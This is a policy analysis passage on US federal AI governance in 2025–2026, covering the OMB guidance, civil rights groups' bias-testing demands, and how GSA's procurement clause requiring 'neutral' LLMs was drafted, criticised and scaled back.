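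Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and three days later gave OMB 60 days to revise the memo. On 6 March the ACLU (2025) and 12 other organisations, including EFF, EPIC and the Leadership Conference, wrote to Russell Vought asking him to keep its main protections. They chose arguments that might appeal to him, pointing out that Trump's own 2020 order on government AI had started the public inventories of AI systems, and that AI which harms people wastes taxpayers' money. They also cited a 2020 statute that requires OMB to give agencies guidance on mitigating "any discriminatory impact or bias" against legally protected groups.

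OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April. It kept more than the groups might have feared.

| Duty on agencies | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Test risky systems before use and monitor them afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| Publish an inventory of AI uses | Yes | Yes |
| Provide a way to appeal | Yes | Yes |
| Stop using systems that don't meet the minimum rules | Yes | Yes |
| Notify people whom an AI-assisted decision harms | Yes | No |
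| Maintain options to opt out of AI decisions | Yes | No |
| Monitor specifically for discrimination | Yes | Only as part of a general check for adverse impacts |

Friedler and Selbst compared the Biden memo closely with its replacement and were struck by how much survived. They also noticed that the words "equity" and "bias" had disappeared. The old memo told agencies to reduce harmful bias even where it was legal, whereas the new one mentions only effects that may break privacy, civil rights or civil liberties laws, and requires "appropriate mitigations". OMB cut the memo by about a third, so some deletions may only reflect editing for length, but Friedler and Selbst thought OMB had probably weakened the discrimination rules deliberately. Friedler helped with the Biden memo, so she has a stake in the comparison, but this also makes her praise for the new memo's continuity more persuasive.

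Writing for the Leadership Conference in *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, Wildgen acknowledged that the new memo reaffirmed trust, safety and fairness, but objected that it left out "critical language around explicit civil rights enforcement and transparency". She was right about civil rights enforcement but only partly right about transparency. Agencies no longer have to notify people when AI contributes to a decision against them, which is a real loss to someone refused a benefit. But agencies must still publish their inventories, and they must also publish their reasons for waiving the minimum rules, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

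The timing weakens the charge that the July order is a "license to discriminate", because the specific duty to monitor for discrimination had already been dropped in April. The order also doesn't repeal any civil rights law or cancel the testing that M-25-21 still requires. An agency that wants to use an LLM to help decide who gets housing aid has to follow both the order and M-25-21.

The AI Action Plan directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework is a voluntary guide that many kinds of organisation can use to manage AI risks. In August 2026, more than a year after the plan, its web page still described a revised version as "in progress". The 2023 text lists fairness, "with their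 harmful biases managed", among the qualities of trustworthy AI, and NIST could delete every mention of DEI without changing that standard. Because the guide is voluntary, deleting the standard as well would remove no legal duty, but companies would lose an official reason to test for bias.

### What the groups want instead

States and cities can still require testing even though federal rules are weaker. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that directs agencies to review and challenge state AI laws, and singles out those on algorithmic discrimination. A civil rights coalition replied, in a statement from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, that only Congress can override state law. The administration seems to accept this, since the order calls on White House advisers to draft legislation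 that would do so. The state and local requirements stand until Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down, but the order also threatens states' broadband funding.

The groups want Congress to write such duties into federal law. In December the Leadership Conference endorsed a bill called the AI Civil Rights Act. On 16 July 2026 the Leadership Conference (2026) and 29 other organisations, including CDT and the National Fair Housing Alliance, sent a fuller list of demands to a House Democratic commission on AI. They asked for mandatory bias testing, with independent audits, in housing, employment, credit, education, insurance, health care and public benefits. They also asked for a right for individuals to sue, enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, and no override of state laws.

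Their central demand is that Congress codify disparate impact liability for companies that build or use AI. The letter argues that victims could almost never prove that a developer meant to discriminate, and that a rule based on intent would reward companies for staying ignorant of what their systems do, for example by not testing a hiring model for problems.

The administration would probably answer that disparate impact liability creates a bad incentive of its own. A company afraid of lawsuits might adjust its model until every group gets similar results, and so treat individuals differently because of their race. The letter doesn't address this objection. One possible reply is that an audit can check for both problems, by comparing results across groups and by changing only the name on an application.

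The letter's examples all involve harm to marginalised groups, such as landlords' software that excludes qualified Black and Latino renters. But the audits it proposes would probably also reveal preferences for Black and female candidates in the hiring models of 2025 and 2026, which the administration says it wants to stop.

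## Can a contract require a neutral model?

A contract has to specify what the vendor must deliver and give the buyer a way to check it. CDT argues that a contract can't do either for ideological neutrality. It called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" on the day Trump signed the order, Axios reported. *Anti-Woke AI is a Technical Mirage*, a CDT post by Amy Winecoff and Chinmay Deshpande, developed the argument two weeks later. In April 2026, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy and EPIC cited the post when they told the General Services Administration (GSA) that neutrality is "neither technically definable nor measurable".

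A newsletter from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) put it less strongly, saying the obstacles make neutral systems "extraordinarily challenging in practice". The difference matters because a contract can ask vendors to get as close to neutrality as they reasonably can if it is only difficult to achieve. If nobody can define neutrality, a vendor doesn't know what it has agreed to.

The four groups also argued that the rules contradict themselves. GSA's draft clause required unbiased AI while naming viewpoints the government disfavours, and they thought it was impossible to comply with both parts. That goes too far, since a model that favours no dogma would logically satisfy both. The argument is stronger against the order, because its definition of DEI could cover even a model that explains the listed concepts and the criticisms of them equally fairly.

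### Three neutral answers to one question

Suppose a federal employee asks a chatbot whether doctors should offer puberty blockers to a 14-year-old who identifies as a different gender. The developer wants a neutral answer and has at least three ways to get one.

The chatbot could aim for balance by giving equal space to people who think the drugs relieve serious distress and to people who worry about long-term effects and a child's ability to consent. But equal space can suggest that the evidence is equally strong on both sides, which might be false. The developer also has to decide which views to include, since some people want a ban, some want doctors to decide case by case, and others want easier access.

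It could have the chatbot refuse to answer. That takes no position, but the employee learns nothing. If the same chatbot readily discusses other disputed treatments for children, its refusal to discuss this one will look like a judgment too.

The chatbot could instead report the scientific consensus, but the developer would have to choose whose consensus to use. The American Academy of Pediatrics reaffirmed its support for gender-affirming care in 2023. England's health service stopped routinely prescribing puberty blockers in 2024 because it found too little evidence that they were safe and effective. An American developer that relied on the academy alone would give a different answer from one that relied on the English decision, and each could say it was following medical authority.

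All three answers are defensible, and someone could call any of them biased. The order doesn't rank them. Its truth-seeking principle favours an answer that reports the evidence and its gaps, while the phrase "neutral, nonpartisan tool" suggests a balanced one. The order's definition of DEI mentions "transgenderism", which lends some support to Samir Jain's fear that officials would object to any information on the subject.

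A chatbot would still be wrong on any of these approaches if it told the employee that all doctors agree, in either direction, or if it insulted parents on one side of the dispute. A contract could forbid clear failures like these without defining the perfect answer, much as it can require competent work without describing every competent decision. It is harder to write terms for the many answers in between.

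### What tests can measure

People who think neutrality is a workable goal usually accept that no model will be perfectly neutral, but argue that developers can approximate it and test how close they have come. Jonathan Stray's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) called for a "clear, consistent, and practical definition" five months before Trump signed the order. Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, also has a project to build tests of neutrality. So the idea didn't start with the administration, and someone can want neutral AI while disliking the order.

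One common test uses paired prompts. A tester asks a model to write the best case for banning puberty blockers for minors, then the best case for allowing them, and compares the two answers for length, quality, warnings and refusals. If the model writes a persuasive page for one side and a short, heavily qualified paragraph for the other, it isn't treating them alike. Repeating this over hundreds of topics would show whether the model consistently leans in one direction. The ability to measure such a lean counts against the strongest version of CDT's claim.

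Another method is to give models the political questionnaires that researchers give to people. Nextgov's *The Pentagon’s ‘woke AI’ problem* (2026) describes a test of several leading models on more than 80 questions from two such questionnaires, with multiple attempts per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the closest to neutral, largely because it refused to give opinions on economic policy, social values and party identity, while several other models answered.

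This result is from 2025, and Anthropic has released newer models since. It is also a narrow measure, because a model that declines to say whether it agrees with a slogan can still slant its account of the evidence on puberty blockers. A model that refused every political question would do well on a questionnaire but would be a poor tool for an agency that has to analyse policy.

In November 2025 RealClearMarkets' *Let's Prevent 'Woke AI' Through Evidence, Not Edict* urged agencies to adopt shared tests, like those private companies were developing, so that neutrality "is assessed empirically rather than ideologically". Shared, published tests would be much better than relying on an official's impression of a few answers. But they wouldn't remove ideology entirely, because somebody has to choose the topics, decide which positions count as the two sides of each, and set how much unevenness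 is acceptable. Paired prompts also work badly where one side has the facts wrong. A model that argues equally well for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism is even-handed, but an agency shouldn't want an even-handed answer when an employee asks whether vaccines cause autism.

A contract could make a neutrality requirement clearer by naming a test and a passing score in advance. The vendor would then know what it had to achieve, even if it thought the test measured neutrality poorly. None of GSA's published drafts did so.

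### The March draft

GSA published its first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on 6 March 2026. Most of it dealt with government data, including who owns it and who may see it. A paragraph near the end required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the Unbiased AI Principles.

GSA's draft made the principles broader than Trump's order did in two ways. The order covers LLMs, but the draft applied the principles to any "AI system", which would have included image generators. The draft also banned vendors from intentionally encoding partisan judgments in a system's outputs, but it left out the order's exception for judgments that a user asks for or can readily see. A vendor could still argue that a partisan speech written at an official's request reflects the official's judgment, but the draft didn't explicitly allow such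 a speech.

The government could test a system at any time for bias, untruthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, using its own benchmarks, which it had no duty to disclose. It could suspend a system until the vendor fixed the problem. If an agency terminated the contract because the vendor had broken the principles, the vendor would owe reasonable decommissioning costs.

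CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy and EPIC objected on 3 April that phrases such as "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" came with no explanation of what they would mean in practice. They listed this objection second, after one to a term that gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. The groups feared that vendors would have to remove safeguards. They also found the term confusing because it exempted vendors from retraining their models, although many refusals come from training.

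EFF's *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026), published the same day, had the same order of priorities. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, called the licence the "most egregious" example and spent only half a sentence on the neutrality rules, which she called "technologically incoherent". She accepted that using procurement to pursue policy goals is often appropriate, but wanted GSA to start over. The joint comments were milder, praising the draft's privacy protections and asking GSA to revise or strike the terms they had criticised.

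Neither document mentions that the licence and the neutrality rule could conflict. A vendor that kept its chatbot neutral by having it decline questions about puberty blockers might have broken the ban on refusals.

Three days earlier, a coalition of civil rights and civil society organisations had commended GSA for seeking comments and said it hoped to "strengthen and expand" the rules. Its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) is hosted on the National Fair Housing Alliance's website. The response reflects a different view of what federal purchasing is for, though this is not an endorsement of the neutrality terms. The draft would have let agencies demand a vendor's documents on known biases and on how its system makes decisions, and groups that want companies to test for discrimination have good reason to want more such terms. The digital rights groups were mainly worried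 about how officials might use the powers the draft would give them.

Contractors disliked the draft too. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell to the government, listed the principles and government evaluations among its members' concerns. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, industry also complained that the neutrality terms lacked objective standards.

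### The June revision

On 17 June, GSA published a new draft that dropped the broad licence and the ban on refusals and limited the clause to LLMs that process government data. The law firm Jenner & Block noted that GSA had become stricter in just one area. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explained that vendors now had to "ensure" compliance with the principles, where the March draft had asked only for commercial efforts. The new draft also listed ways a vendor might introduce ideology, including through its choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

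GSA dropped the reference to DEI and banned manipulation that favoured any "ideological dogma". This removed most of the textual basis for the groups' argument that the clause contradicted itself, but vendors now had to work out what counted as dogma without even one example.

EPIC, CDT, EFF and Upturn filed their comments on 3 August. They welcomed the removal of the "all lawful purposes" term and the stronger protections for data and privacy, but asked GSA to delete the neutrality provision, arguing that undefined standards could make models less accurate, reliable and safe. Their best argument was about the combined effect of the provision's parts. The government would choose its own benchmarks for an undefined requirement and decide whether a model had passed. It could then end the contract and leave the vendor to pay for decommissioning. Each power might be reasonable alone, since customers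 normally test what they buy, but together they would let an administration pressure a developer over its model's politics without ever stating a rule.

GSA had softened two of these terms. Contracting officers would have to cap decommissioning costs in advance, and the government would have to reveal its benchmarks if it used them to justify action against a vendor. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), from a group that represents small technology companies, objected that this disclosure would come too late, when the government was already trying to terminate a company's contract. The association acknowledged that secrecy is useful because a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass them. It proposed a sensible compromise in which the government would give vendors a general description of its benchmarks when they sign, and a reasonable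 time to fix any failure.

ACT also called the principles "unworkable as written". The draft banned vendors from intentionally embedding ideological judgments through training data selection. Every developer selects training data, so ACT concluded that virtually all LLMs would break the rule. That reading is too broad, because a developer can select data without trying to promote an ideology. But a developer that leaves out extremist forums has made a deliberate choice about political content, and it couldn't tell from the draft whether an official would object.

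A more practical problem was that many vendors don't build the models they sell. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that companies that integrate or use someone else's model generally can't "guarantee model neutrality". They can change a system prompt or check a sample of answers, but they can't retrain the model. The coalition warned that a related duty to keep improving a system and check its outputs against verified facts would in effect require a separate government version of each commercial model. That would be expensive, though it would leave the public version unchanged.

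GSA received more than 75 comments (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which sells data software to the government, asked GSA to withdraw the rule completely, calling it irrational to hold a platform company responsible for how another company's AI behaves. The software trade group BSA said the principles were infeasible to implement. By August, companies with little interest in the rights groups' free speech arguments were telling GSA much the same thing about neutrality.

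### The clause GSA issued

GSA issued the clause around 1 October as a "class deviation", which lets the agency use new terms before finishing a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on 19 October. It applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which an LLM is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

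GSA has dropped the neutrality requirement. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency removed the list of principles and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Vendors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to build a model that prioritises "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledges uncertainty. This is close to the order's truth-seeking principle, but vendors only have to try to meet it.

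This makes the clause much easier to apply. If an agency complained about the answer on puberty blockers, the vendor could show which medical sources it had relied on and how it had trained the model to report disagreement. A court or contracting officer could then judge whether those efforts were reasonable without deciding what the neutral answer would have been.

The clause still provides for government testing, however, including for "unsolicited ideological content". Vendors must also provide documents on request about how they test for compliance with the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists those principles. A vendor would presumably have to look them up in the order, which still names DEI.

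| Term | March draft | June draft | Issued clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to be neutral | "Commercial efforts" | Must "ensure" | Removed |
| DEI named as a dogma | Yes | No | No |
| Government may run automated tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government may suspend use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

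The groups were mostly pleased with the revised GSA clause. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT said the "really scaled-back version will have significantly fewer harmful effects" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). But Anex-Ries still thought an official could read "objectivity" broadly enough to push a vendor towards a political agenda.

McSherry was more worried about the testing. She wanted the government to check models for bias, but she didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared it could really mean refusing to work with companies whose content officials had decided was ideological. The word "unsolicited" gives vendors some protection, because an answer about transgender care isn't unsolicited if an employee asked for it. But the clause lets the government test for any other factors it chooses, and it can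 stop using a model without showing that the vendor failed any test.

Industry groups share the credit for these changes with the civil liberties groups. In its *PSC Statement on GSA AI Clause Comments* (2026), the Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, had also welcomed the narrower licence. Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026) reports that the issued clause included changes some industry groups had requested. GSA deleted the list of principles, as CDT and its partners had asked, but the new effort standard resembles the "commercially reasonable efforts" that the contractors' coalition had proposed for the fact-checking duty. A GSA spokesperson said the agency wanted to clarify vendors' obligations and "improve commercial workability", which sounds more like the contractors' argument than the civil liberties groups'.

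Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to GSA's removal of the principles. She thought the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually", but noted that GSA was limited in what it could do while the order stands. The order still requires both principles in new LLM contracts, but GSA's clause no longer spells out either. An agency could try adding its own neutrality term. GSA could also restore one in the formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment but has no date yet.
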